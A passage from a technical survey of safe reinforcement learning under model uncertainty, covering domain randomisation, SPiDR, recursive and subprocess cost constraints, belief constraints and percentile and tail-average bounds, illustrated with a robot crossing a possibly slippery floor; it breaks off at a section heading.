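All of these problems arise when engineers train a robot in simulation. They often use domain randomisation, which trains one policy in many simulators whose physical parameters, such as mass or friction, come from a distribution. That distribution acts as the belief. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) describes domain randomisation as risk-neutral towards model uncertainty because the policy maximises average performance.

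*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) models the simulators as a set of MDPs. Training picks one at random without revealing which. In its theory, the paper stresses the value of memory, because a policy with memory can infer from experience which environment it is in. A memoryless policy can't carry out Test-first unless the state includes the test result.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a safety bound to this kind of training. If $C_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected discounted cost of policy $\pi$ in the simulator with parameters $\xi$, and $J_\xi(\pi)$ is its expected reward, the direct approach is

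$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big]\le d.$$

This is an expected constraint over simulators. The real cost can exceed it because the average hides an expensive simulator, or because reality is more expensive than any simulator. Writing $\bar C$ for the average simulated cost and $C_{\max}$ for the highest, the difference splits into

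$$C_{\text{real}}-\bar C=\big(C_{\max}-\bar C\big)+\big(C_{\text{real}}-C_{\max}\big).$$

If the real floor is slippery and one of the simulators models it correctly, the first part is $0.40-0.049=0.351$ and the second is zero. In that case, a worst-case constraint over the simulators would prevent the problem, but it can't remove the second part when that part is positive.

### An unsafe policy from nearly perfect simulators

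An example in the appendix of *SPiDR* isolates the second part. An agent chooses once between actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, then stays permanently in one of two states. One state gives reward 1 and cost 1 at every step, and the other gives neither.

| Probability of reaching the costly state | Every simulator | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $1/2+\varepsilon$ | $1/2+2\varepsilon$ |
| $a_2$ | $1/2$ | $1/2+\varepsilon$ |

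The budget equals the simulated cost of $a_1$, so training allows $a_1$ and selects it because it earns more reward. In reality, only $a_2$ stays within the budget. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the budget is 4.59 and the real cost of $a_1$ is 4.68. The same failure occurs for every positive $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4, so it can happen even when the simulators are arbitrarily close to reality.

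In this example, the whole excess of 0.09 comes from the mismatch. All the simulators are identical, so averaging makes no difference, and a worst-case constraint over them would also result in $a_1$. This differs from the explanation given by As and colleagues, who attribute the unsafe result partly to the averaged constraint and partly to the mismatch.

The example also relies on a budget with no slack. The excess shrinks to zero with $\varepsilon$, and even at $\varepsilon=1/4$ it is only a third of the budget. The example proves that accurate simulators don't guarantee safety, but not that small errors cause large violations.

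### From simulated cost to real cost

As and colleagues next bound how large the violation can be. If $P_\xi$ and $P^*$ are the simulated and real transition probabilities, then

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D(P_\xi,P^*)(s,a)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move between next states to turn one distribution into the other. The constant $L$ limits how much the real expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. The inner average covers the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation, with less weight on later steps.

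The proof compares the simulator with reality one step at a time. A wrong prediction of the next state changes the expected future cost by at most $L$ times the distance $D$. Adding up these errors over a run gives the second term. In the appendix example, $L$ is 10, so the factor in front is 90. The simulators are wrong only at the first step, by 0.01, and that step accounts for a tenth of the discounted visits. The second term is $90\times0.1\times0.01=0.09$, exactly the excess.

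The inequality accounts for averaging as well as mismatch, because it compares every simulator with reality. If the real floor is slippery, most simulators differ greatly from it, and the second term must be at least 0.351 for Fast.

### Penalising disagreement

SPiDR ("Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization") turns this inequality into a training method. In principle, it adds a penalty to each step's cost, equal to $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest distance between any simulator and reality at that point. A policy whose average penalised cost is within the budget must then meet the budget in reality.

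Neither $L$ nor the distance to reality is available in simulation, so the algorithm uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute. At every step it runs the chosen action in $n$ additional simulators and records their next states $s'_1,\dots,s'_n$. The cost becomes

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),\qquad v(s,a)=\sum_j\mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big),$$

where $j$ runs over the components of the state, such as position and speed, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The rest of the training stays the same, so engineers can combine the method with any standard algorithm for constrained problems.

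Disagreement is an imperfect measure of error. If all the simulators were deterministic and made the same mistake, $v$ would be zero however large the mistake was. In the appendix example, $v$ is about 0.25 for either action only because identical simulators produce different random outcomes, so it doesn't measure the actual error. The penalty gives a safe result only if $\lambda$ is almost exactly 0.36. A smaller value permits some use of $a_1$, and a larger one rules out every policy. This sensitivity comes from the tight budget, but in any problem $\lambda$ has to cover an error that nobody can measure from simulations alone.

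### What the safety theorem assumes

The main safety theorem applies to the ideal penalty, which uses the true distance between the simulator and the real system. The theorem assumes that this distance is finite, that expected future cost changes gradually between neighbouring states, and that some policy meets the penalised constraint. If no such policy exists, As and colleagues recommend improving the simulator or learning safely on the real system.

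A second theorem justifies the substitute. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$\max_\xi D(P_\xi,P^*)(s,a)\ \le\ C_1v(s,a)+C_2\varepsilon+\sqrt{C_3/n}+C_4/n.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the KL divergence of reality and of each simulator from the average model, and the constants depend on quantities such as the size of the state space and $\alpha$. The theorem also assumes that the state space is bounded and that the sampled next states always vary by some minimum amount, which rules out the deterministic case above.

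Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but leaves $C_2\varepsilon$ unchanged. The KL condition also fails if something can happen in reality that every simulator rules out, because the divergence is then infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. On their conference poster, As and colleagues call disagreement "a good heuristic", which fairly describes the version they actually run.

The appendix recommends choosing $\lambda$ partly on the real system. Engineers first pick a range that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then deploy a policy trained with the largest value and reduce $\lambda$ until the real cost is close to the budget. The first deployment is safe only if the initial value is large enough, and choosing such a value requires knowing beforehand how accurate the simulator is.

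### Results in simulation

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six simulated tasks, under conditions outside the training distribution. For a four-legged robot, for example, they changed the floor friction and body density, neither of which had varied in training. SPiDR stayed within the cost budget on all six tasks, while ordinary domain randomisation and training in a single simulator both exceeded it on every task.

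The race-car task had the most realistic mismatch. The training simulator ignored the forces between tyres and ground, while the test simulator included them and detailed motor dynamics. SPiDR was the only method that met the budget. Widening the range of throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 didn't make domain randomisation safe, presumably because no throttle setting reproduces the missing tyre forces.

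The main baseline was RAMU, Queeney and Benosman's method, which applies a risk measure to model uncertainty. It performed about as well as SPiDR on four of the tasks but much worse on the race car. As and colleagues varied the number of simulators on three tasks, where SPiDR needed about eight for the disagreement estimate to keep costs within budget. Using up to 32 added little to the training time.

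In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) trained each method in 2,048 simulators and evaluated it in 64 new environments. One task was to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost budget of 10, and the other was to drive behind another vehicle, with a budget of 20.

| Method | Hazard task: cost | Hazard task: reward | Driving: cost | Driving: reward |
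|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simulator | 29.62 | 91.43 | 30.98 | 284 |
| Domain randomisation | 35.92 | 83.17 | 21.58 | 405 |
| Adversarial training | 24.07 | 12.90 | 27.80 | 366 |
| SPiDR | 11.20 | 43.44 | 18.53 | 280 |
| Han and Feng's method | 8.86 | 49.59 | 16.80 | 365 |

Domain randomisation had an average cost of 9.63 on the hazard task during training, only just within the budget. Its cost in the new environments was nearly four times as high. SPiDR avoided most of this increase but still slightly exceeded the budget, although As and colleagues had found it safe on a version of the same task. SPiDR also earned about half as much reward as domain randomisation. Han and Feng observed that a SPiDR agent sometimes stopped to avoid further cost. The differences in driving reward are less informative because the rewards varied widely between runs.

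Han and Feng's method estimates the new environment's properties from early experience and acts cautiously until the estimate improves. Its safety argument assumes that the training distribution includes the real environment, so it too is vulnerable if that environment is left out. The comparison also comes from a paper proposing a competing method, although its results agree with the original paper's on domain randomisation.

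### Two real robots

As and colleagues then trained policies entirely in simulation and ran them on two machines. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and the cost of hitting an obstacle grew with the car's kinetic energy. A Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow speed and turning commands, and it incurred a cost of 1 for every time step in which any joint was too close to the end of its range. They trained policies with five random seeds and ran five trials on the car and ten trials per policy on the Go1.

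On both machines, SPiDR's average cost stayed within the budget. Domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it in reality. The result on the Go1 was the same with a different learning algorithm.

Caution did little harm to performance in these tests. The policies trained with domain randomisation often drove the car past its goal, so SPiDR's slower policies did better at the task as well. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward in the move from simulation to reality. SPiDR completed every trial without falling, while RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials. This last comparison is somewhat unfair to RAMU, which trained in a single simulator and, As and colleagues suggest, might have transferred better with domain randomisation.

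A simpler precaution is to train with a lower budget than the real one. On the car, this reduced the real cost, but even a training budget of zero didn't bring it within the real budget, partly because the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met such a strict constraint. A lower budget also applies the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR adds the most caution where the simulators disagree.

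These results are good evidence that the penalty helps, but two machines and a few trials can't show how often it would fail on a new robot. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* uses SPiDR for a less demanding purpose. In its simulated tests, it uses SPiDR to train conservative starting policies, which are then improved by further learning.

### Testing a policy without relying on the simulator

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and doesn't certify a particular policy in a particular real environment. In their own tests on three benchmarks, SPiDR stayed safe, but it earned less reward than their method and needed a separately tuned penalty for each environment.

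The alternative uses real data from a safe policy already in operation. For each recorded action, it divides the new policy's probability of choosing that action by the old policy's. Multiplying these ratios along a run shows how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. Weighting each run's recorded cost by this product and averaging over the runs estimates the new policy's real cost before anyone deploys it. The company switches policies only if an upper confidence limit on that cost is within the budget.

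An inaccurate simulator can produce poor candidates and increase the amount of data the test needs, but it doesn't affect the guarantee. The experiments allowed a probability of at most 10% of ever deploying an unsafe policy, regardless of the number of updates. This probability is over the data in one real environment, so safe results in imagined environments can't compensate for harm in the real one.

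The test works best when the policies are similar. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each action in a ten-step run, that run gets a weight of 1,024, and the estimate becomes very noisy. The proof assumes a known limit on these weights. If the true weights exceed it, the method cuts them off and may underestimate the cost. The proof also assumes that the real dynamics stay the same and that a safe policy already exists, so the test can't certify the first robot a company puts on an unfamiliar floor.

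## Bounds that hold at the start and fail later

An expected constraint usually applies once, at the initial belief. The robot's belief changes as it learns, so a plan that meets the bound at the start can violate it at a later belief.

Suppose a sensor at the edge of the floor gives a warning on 90% of slippery floors and 10% of dry ones. The robot starts with belief 0.1 that the floor is slippery, so it sees a warning with probability $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1=0.18$. Its belief in a slippery floor then rises to $0.09/0.18=0.5$, and Fast fails with probability

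$$0.5\times0.40+0.5\times0.01=0.205.$$

Without a warning, the belief falls to about 0.012, and Fast fails with probability about 0.015. The average failure probability over both cases is still 0.049, so the initial bound of 0.05 allows the robot to drive fast even after a warning.

The robot could also react to the warning. In each row below, it drives fast if there is no warning.

| After a warning | Failure after a warning | Overall failure | Overall success | Average energy |
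|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.205 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 1.00 |
| Slow | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.920 | 1.18 |
| Test-first | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.929 | 1.36 |

Slowing down after a warning uses 18% more energy on average and prevents almost two thirds of the failures. A planner that minimises energy still does not slow down, because both bounds already hold without the extra energy use.

A worst-case constraint has the same weakness if it applies only at the start. Suppose the robot picks Fast with probability 0.05 and Slow otherwise. On a slippery floor it fails with probability 0.0485, which meets the worst-case bound of 0.05. Once it has picked Fast, its probability of failure there is 0.40.

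### Why the right choice depends on what did not happen

Value iteration works because the best action in a state depends only on what can follow from that state. Bellman's principle of optimality expresses the same idea: whatever remains of an optimal plan is optimal for the situation it has reached. A bound on the initial average breaks this principle. Let $f_W$ be the probability of failure after a warning and $f_N$ the probability without one. The constraint is

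$$0.18f_W+0.82f_N\le0.05.$$

If the robot drives fast when there is no warning, the constraint allows $f_W$ up to 0.21, so Fast is acceptable after a warning. If it drives slowly when there is no warning, $f_N$ is 0.03 and the limit on $f_W$ drops to 0.14, which rules Fast out. The robot therefore has to know how much risk it would have taken without a warning to decide what to do after one.

Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) described this problem for known MDPs. It showed that a constraint on expected frequencies can leave only one optimal policy, and that this policy can violate Bellman's principle. Constraints on each run don't have this drawback.

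Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, replied that a form of the principle still holds if the constraint changes along the way, because moving to a later state uses up some of the slack. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) solves Haviv's example similarly, with a "risk-to-go" that accompanies the plan.

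Researchers call a plan time consistent if, at every later time, the rest of it is still optimal for the problem that starts there. According to *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022), whether a plan is time consistent depends on which family of later problems one considers. Driving fast is consistent if the problem that starts after a warning has a limit of 0.21, but it is not permitted if that problem keeps the original limit of 0.05.

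### A rover and two tunnels

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study the problem when part of the state is hidden. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the planner receives only observations that depend on the state. An unknown model fits this framework if the full state is the pair $(s,m)$, where $s$ is the physical state and $m$ is the true model. The planner sees $s$ but not $m$, and $m$ never changes:

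$$T\big((s,m),a,(s',m)\big)=P_m(s,a,s').$$

The belief over the hidden part of the state is then the belief over models, so results for finite POMDPs apply to any finite list of models with finitely many states and actions.

In one example, a rover can drive through tunnel A, which offers more reward, or tunnel B, which has no rocks. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and crossing rocks damages the wheels, at a cost of 10. The expected total cost must not exceed 5. A sensor reports whether A is rocky and is correct with probability 0.8. The expected cost of entering A is 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it reports none. Before the report, the expected cost is 5, so the constraint allows a plan that enters A after either report.

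Ho and colleagues formalize this in a small counterexample. A policy that always chooses A earns 12, and the best alternative, which commits to B from the start, earns 10. Both have an expected cost of 5. The optimal policy therefore chooses A even after a report of rocks, although B would then keep the expected cost within the bound. This choice satisfies the constraint only because the other report leads to a cost of 2. If that cost were 3, the average would be 5.5 and the same action after the same report would break the constraint.

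They call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". It follows from how the problem is stated, so a better algorithm would not remove it. Planning again after each observation doesn't fully solve it either. In the counterexample, a rover that heads for A and then reapplies the bound turns away whenever the sensor reports rocks. It earns less reward than if it had committed to B at the start, because it chose its first step as part of a plan that it later abandoned. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* makes the same criticism of planners that impose an averaged constraint only at the initial belief, namely that what the robot plans to do later differs from what it will do.

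### A budget that moves with the plan

Ho and colleagues' solution is to apply the constraint at every belief the policy can reach, after subtracting the cost already spent. If $D_t$ is the budget left at time $t$ and $C(b_t,a_t)$ is the expected cost of the action taken at belief $b_t$, then

$$D_0=d,\qquad D_{t+1}=\frac{D_t-C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma},$$

and the expected cost of the rest of the policy must satisfy $V_C^\pi(b_t)\le D_t$ at every step. Dividing by $\gamma$ adjusts for discounting. After a report of rocks, the rover still has its full budget of 5, so it may not enter a tunnel with an expected cost of 8. A lucky report can no longer pay for an unlucky one.

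The budget uses the belief at the time of each action. If the rover later discovers that an earlier stretch did more damage than expected, the formula doesn't deduct the difference.

In the floor example, the robot has spent nothing when it sees the warning, so the limit is still 0.05. This rules out Fast after a warning, and the cheapest permitted plan is to slow down. That plan still fails on a slippery floor with probability

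$$0.9\times0.03+0.1\times0.40=0.067,$$

because the sensor misses one slippery floor in ten. It meets the recursive bound but would break a worst-case bound of 0.05. Ho and colleagues likewise place their constraint between an average over all observations and a worst case. It still averages over the hidden state, but it does so separately for each sequence of observations.

The recursive constraint also removes the need to choose randomly between a risky plan and a safe one, because every plan that might be chosen must be acceptable on its own. The robot can take the one with the highest reward, so some optimal policy is deterministic whenever an acceptable policy exists.

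Adding the remaining budget to the belief state restores Bellman's principle, so dynamic programming works. Ho and colleagues' algorithm, ARCS, builds a tree of possible histories and stores the belief, the remaining budget, and upper and lower bounds on reward and cost at each node. It repeatedly extends the tree, updates the values backwards from the leaves, and removes branches that cannot meet the budget or cannot be optimal. Beyond the edge of the tree, it uses a fallback policy that approximately minimises cost.

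ARCS has to verify that this fallback will never exceed the budget, and its test is conservative. If the fallback can cost up to 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, a budget of 10 is enough for any number of steps, but a budget of 3 covers only three. When ARCS finishes, its policy meets every constraint and earns a reward within a chosen distance of the best possible. But it may never finish, even if an acceptable policy exists.

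### What the recursive constraint costs

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with a standard algorithm for the initial bound, both with and without replanning at each step. Their tests included the tunnel problems, a game in which one of two doors hides a tiger, and three tasks in which a rover chooses rocks to sample. ARCS had no breaches, which are trials in which the remaining budget falls below zero.

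| Problem | Initial bound: breaches | Initial bound: reward | Replanning: breaches | Replanning: reward | ARCS: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 10.00 |
| Tiger | 75% | −1.69 | 14% | −2.98 | −5.75 |
| 4 rocks | 51% | 10.43 | 78% | 1.68 | 6.52 |
| 7 rocks | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 11.77 |
| 8 rocks | 36% | 10.78 | 20% | 11.17 | 6.61 |
| Larger tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 1.03 |

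The breach rates show that the problem is common in these tasks, but they aren't a fair comparison of the methods, since only ARCS tries to prevent breaches of this kind. The rewards are more informative. The recursive constraint reduced the reward by about 2% with seven rocks and by 39% with eight.

Some of the loss may come from the search rather than the constraint. When Ho and colleagues set the budget too high to matter, ARCS reached a reward of 14.9 with seven rocks in 300 seconds, while a standard unconstrained planner reached 23.9. With four rocks, both reached 16.9, so the constraint more likely explains ARCS's lower reward under tighter budgets there.

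### A separate bound for every continuation

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, bound only the cost still to come. After every history $h$ that the policy can produce, the expected discounted cost of the continuation must satisfy

$$V_C^\pi(h)\le\theta(s),$$

where the limit $\theta(s)$ depends on the current state $s$. Past costs don't count. A robot that has been careful so far can't use its savings to justify a dangerous final stretch, as it could with a carried-over budget. On the other hand, a robot that has already caused harm gets a new allowance, so this constraint alone doesn't limit the total.

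Gan and Mandal show that stationary (memoryless) policies can be suboptimal under this constraint. In their example, a process starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability and then moves to $s_3$, where one action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other gives neither. The cost limit is 0 at $s_1$ and 1 elsewhere. A stationary policy must always choose the action without the reward, because the other would break the limit for runs that began in $s_1$. A policy that depends on the starting state can take the reward after $s_2$, for an expected total reward of $\gamma/2$.

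Finding the best stationary policy is also NP-hard, even if the policy only has to be approximately optimal and may violate the constraints slightly. The proof again uses 3SAT, with a state for each variable where the policy sets it to true or false. A stationary policy must make the same choice whichever clause led to that state. A policy with memory can choose differently for each clause, so its choices don't have to be consistent, which removes the hard part of the problem.

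Gan and Mandal's algorithm suggests why the more general class of policies can be easier to optimise. For each state, the algorithm keeps a set of pairs, each a total reward and a total cost that a policy might achieve from there. It starts with a set that is certainly too large. On each pass, it removes pairs that exceed the state's limit or that no choice of action can produce from the pairs remaining in the next states. The sets converge to the pairs that permitted policies can achieve.

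To run the policy, the planner picks the pair with the highest reward at the start and uses it as a target. At each step, it replaces the target with a new one for the next state. The target contains all the information about the past that the policy needs, so the planner never has to list all possible histories.

The algorithm rounds the pairs to a grid so that it can finish in a limited time. For a fixed discount factor, the computation time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The resulting policy earns within $\epsilon$ of the best permitted reward and exceeds each limit by at most $\delta$. The computation can still take a long time, because the grid has about 16 million points per state with a discount factor of 0.9 and both tolerances at 0.1, and it grows exponentially with the number of separate costs. Gan and Mandal's code avoids checking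 every point, but the example they report has only four states and five actions.

The algorithm assumes a finite MDP with known probabilities. A planner with an unknown model could treat each history as a state, which makes every state observable, but there are then infinitely many states, as *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) notes for POMDPs in general. The constraint's definition still applies to beliefs, but the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

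McMahan's *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives another efficient approximation for constrained MDPs. It covers limits on expected cost and on the probability of exceeding a budget, including "anytime" versions. Gan and Mandal explain that anytime constraints limit the cost accumulated so far, whereas their own constraint limits the cost still to come.

### Requiring every future belief to be safe

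A planner can also constrain the beliefs themselves. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* requires the robot's belief to assign at least a set probability to being in a safe place, at every step within the planning horizon and for every observation the robot might receive.

The planner checks each belief twice, before and after the observation. The first check uses the average over all possible observations, so it can't replace the second. In the floor example, the average failure probability of 0.049 passes, but the probability of 0.205 after a warning doesn't. The first check is still useful because the planner samples only a few observations, and the average can reveal danger in the ones it missed. If the planner checked every possible observation, the first check would be redundant, because an average of acceptable values is acceptable.

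If any sampled belief is unsafe, the planner deletes the action that led to it and corrects the estimated values of earlier actions. The search tree therefore contains only actions that have passed this check, even if the search stops early. Methods that penalize violations satisfy their constraint only once the search has converged. The planner's guarantee covers only the part of the tree built so far, and the requirement can be impossible to meet if the robot's starting position or movements are unbounded.

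A limit on each belief also guarantees little about safety over many steps. After each check, the planner discards the unsafe possibilities, since a robot that is still running must have been safe so far. If the robot has a 0.95 probability of staying safe at each of ten steps, it gets through all ten with probability $0.95^{10}=0.60$. Raising that overall probability to 0.95 would require about 0.995 per step. The recursive constraint avoids this problem by limiting the expected cost of all remaining steps.

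Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, require only that, with a chosen probability, every belief along the way is safe. They criticise the usual chance constraint, which limits the probability of an unsafe run, because at the initial belief it mixes runs with different observations. Imposing it at every later belief partly fixes this.

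Their version depends heavily on the chosen probability. Driving fast past the warning produces an acceptable belief in 82% of cases, so it satisfies the constraint if that probability is 80% and violates it if it is 90%. At 80%, the constraint does not limit the danger in the remaining cases, so driving fast would still be allowed even if it were certain to fail after every warning.

The planner can test such a requirement without examining every sampled sequence. With 100 sequences and a required share of 90%, it can accept an action after 90 have passed or reject it after 11 have failed.

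### The original commitment and the new evidence

The best defence of the initial bound is that it matches the commitment somebody made. If a company promises that at most 5% of crossings will end in an accident, driving fast past warnings keeps that promise over many independent floors. A stricter rule uses more energy, and in Ho and colleagues' tests it sometimes gave up much of the reward. The company may reasonably prefer to use the full 5% risk where it saves the most energy.

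The objection to the initial bound is that the robot knows more when it acts than when it planned. After a warning, a person in its path faces a 20.5% chance of an accident. Chong and colleagues propose that constraints should apply only to things we control. At that point the robot controls only how it crosses this floor, and it can still cut the risk to 3%. This makes the initial bound hard to defend when an observation identifies who is in danger and a safer action is still available.

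The objection is weaker when no such action exists. After a warning, the best of the three policies succeeds with probability 0.855, so none of them can meet a satisfaction bound of 0.90 at that belief. Imposing the bound there would reject every plan because of the warning alone. A recursive safety bound can cause similar problems if a very unlikely observation would leave the robot with no safe option, since the robot must then avoid any route on which that observation could occur.

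Bounds on later beliefs can also discourage learning. Suppose the robot can switch off its warning sensor. Its belief then stays at 0.1, so Fast meets the recursive bound with a failure probability of 0.049 and uses 1 unit of energy. With the sensor on, the robot has to slow down after warnings and uses 1.18 units on average. A planner that minimises energy will switch the sensor off. Under the initial bound, switching it off never saves energy, because a planner can always ignore information that takes no energy to collect. Anyone who imposes a recursive bound should therefore decide which sensors the robot must keep on.

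## Percentiles and tail averages between the mean and the worst case

The expected constraint permits Fast even though it fails in 40% of runs on a slippery floor, while the worst-case constraint forbids Fast even if only one floor in a million is slippery. Percentile constraints and tail averages lie between these extremes, and each has a setting that controls how much weight unlikely models get.

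A percentile constraint requires the bound to hold in models that carry at least a stated share of the belief. For a bound $d$ on the probability of failure and a share $1-\delta$, it is

$$\sum_{m:\,h_m(\pi)\le d} b(m)\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

Fast fails in 1% of runs on a dry floor, and the belief assigns a 90% probability to a dry floor. Fast therefore meets the bound of 0.05 at a share of 90% but not at 95%, which must include the slippery floor. Slow and Test-first meet the bound at any share, because neither fails in more than 3% of runs on either floor.

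The same kind of constraint works for success. Fast and Test-first both reach the satisfaction bound of 0.90 on a dry floor, so they pass at 90% and fail at 95%. If a planner imposes a safety bound and a satisfaction bound separately at 90%, a policy may break them in different models and meet both in models with only 80% of the belief. A 90% constraint on the pair has to require that both bounds hold in the same models.

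A tail average, or CVaR, is the average result over the worst stated fraction $\alpha$ of the belief. To compute it, the planner sorts the models from most to least harmful and goes down the list until it has collected a total weight of $\alpha$. For Fast, the worst quarter of the belief contains the whole weight of the slippery floor and 0.15 of the dry floor's weight:

$$\frac{0.1\times0.40+0.15\times0.01}{0.25}=0.166.$$

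| Policy | Average failure, whole belief | Worst quarter | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.049 | 0.166 | 0.40 |
| Slow | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.03 |
| Test-first | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.03 |

Fast only just meets the 0.05 bound on average, so even a slightly more cautious constraint rules it out. Its tail average stays within the bound only if the tail fraction is at least 97.5%.

A tail-average constraint at fraction $\alpha$ is stricter than a percentile constraint at share $1-\alpha$. If the models that break the bound had a total weight of $\alpha$ or more, they would make up the whole tail, so its average would exceed the bound.

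### From the average to the worst case

The tail average has a second definition, known as its dual form. Let nature replace the belief $b$ with another belief $q$, but without multiplying any model's weight by more than $1/\alpha$. The tail average is the worst expected value that nature can achieve:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\max_{q}\sum_m q(m)\,h_m(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q(m)\le\frac{b(m)}{\alpha},\quad \sum_m q(m)=1.$$

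This holds because $\alpha q(m)$ never exceeds $b(m)$ and sums to $\alpha$, so $\alpha q$ is a part of the belief with total weight $\alpha$. Averaging with $q$ means averaging over that part, and the most harmful such part is the tail.

For the average over the worst quarter, nature may multiply each weight by up to four. It raises the slippery floor's weight from 0.1 to 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for the dry floor, which gives $0.4\times0.40+0.6\times0.01=0.166$, as before.

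At $\alpha=1$, nature can't raise any weight, so the tail average is the ordinary average. With a finite list of models, the tail average equals the worst case once $\alpha$ is no larger than the most harmful model's weight, because nature can then put all the weight on that model. For Fast, this happens at $\alpha=0.1$.

The dual form also shows how a tail average protects against errors in the belief. If 15% of floors are slippery instead of 10%, the true weight is 1.5 times the robot's, which corresponds to $\alpha=2/3$. Fast's tail average at that fraction is 0.069, the same as its true average failure probability. A policy that meets the bound at $\alpha=2/3$ meets it on average for every belief whose weights are at most 1.5 times the robot's. But a tail average gives no protection against a model that the belief leaves out, because a weight of zero stays zero when multiplied.

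Other limits on nature lead to other compromises. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, start from a series of nested parameter sets, each with its own confidence level, and use them to specify which probability distributions over the parameters are admissible. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, let nature choose any belief but charge it for moving away from $b$. The charge is the KL divergence between the two beliefs divided by a constant $\beta$. Applied to the probability of failure, the result is

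$$\max_q\Big\{\sum_m q(m)h_m(\pi)-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,b)\Big\}=\frac1\beta\log\sum_m b(m)\,e^{\beta h_m(\pi)}.$$

Nature does best by multiplying each weight by $e^{\beta h_m(\pi)}$ and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. With $\beta$ at about 4.6, the slippery floor gets a weight of 0.4, the same as in the average over the worst quarter. The result approaches the ordinary average as $\beta$ shrinks to 0 and the worst case as $\beta$ grows.

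Grau-Moya and colleagues use this formula to build a planner that redraws the model at every step. They call the limit of small $\beta$ Bayesian planning, but the belief stays fixed during planning, so this limit amounts to planning in the average model and has the same errors.

### What each constraint leaves out

A percentile constraint doesn't limit how badly a plan does under the excluded models. At a share of 90%, Fast would pass even if it were certain to fail on every slippery floor. A planner that minimises energy can therefore save energy by choosing a plan that is more dangerous under those models.

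The percentile constraint can also rule out spreading risk across two plans that each satisfy it. Suppose a floor is wet with probability 0.1, oily with probability 0.1 and otherwise dry, and the constraint requires a failure rate of at most 5% on floors that hold at least 90% of the belief. Plan A fails in 40% of runs on wet floors and 1% elsewhere, while plan B fails in 40% of runs on oily floors and 1% elsewhere, so each plan satisfies the constraint. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between them, it fails in 20.5% of runs on both wet and oily floors. The mixture breaks the constraint because it meets the 5% limit only on dry floors, which hold 80% of the belief.

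The tail average over the worst tenth instead falls, from 0.40 for either plan to 0.205 for the mixture. The tail average is convex, so a mixture's tail average never exceeds the weighted average of the plans' separate tail averages. Queeney and Benosman list convexity among six properties that researchers have proposed for risk measures in robotics.

Tail averages still allow good results to offset bad ones, but only within the tail. If a policy fails in 1% of runs on dry floors, a bound of 0.05 permits these failure probabilities on the slippery one:

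| Constraint | Highest permitted failure when slippery |
|---|---|
| Average over the whole belief | 0.41 |
| Average over the worst quarter | 0.11 |
| Average over the worst tenth | 0.05 |

A constraint on the tail average can still allow a policy to be much more dangerous in very unlikely models. If the average over the worst tenth must be at most 0.05, a policy that is certain to cause harm in one model and harmless in all others can pass if that model has a weight of at most 0.005. With the same bound, the expected constraint allows weights up to 0.05.

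A percentile suits a promise where the size of a shortfall doesn't matter, such as a contract with a fixed penalty for missing a success rate. A tail average is better when people could be harmed, because the amount of harm matters a great deal.

### Computing a percentile

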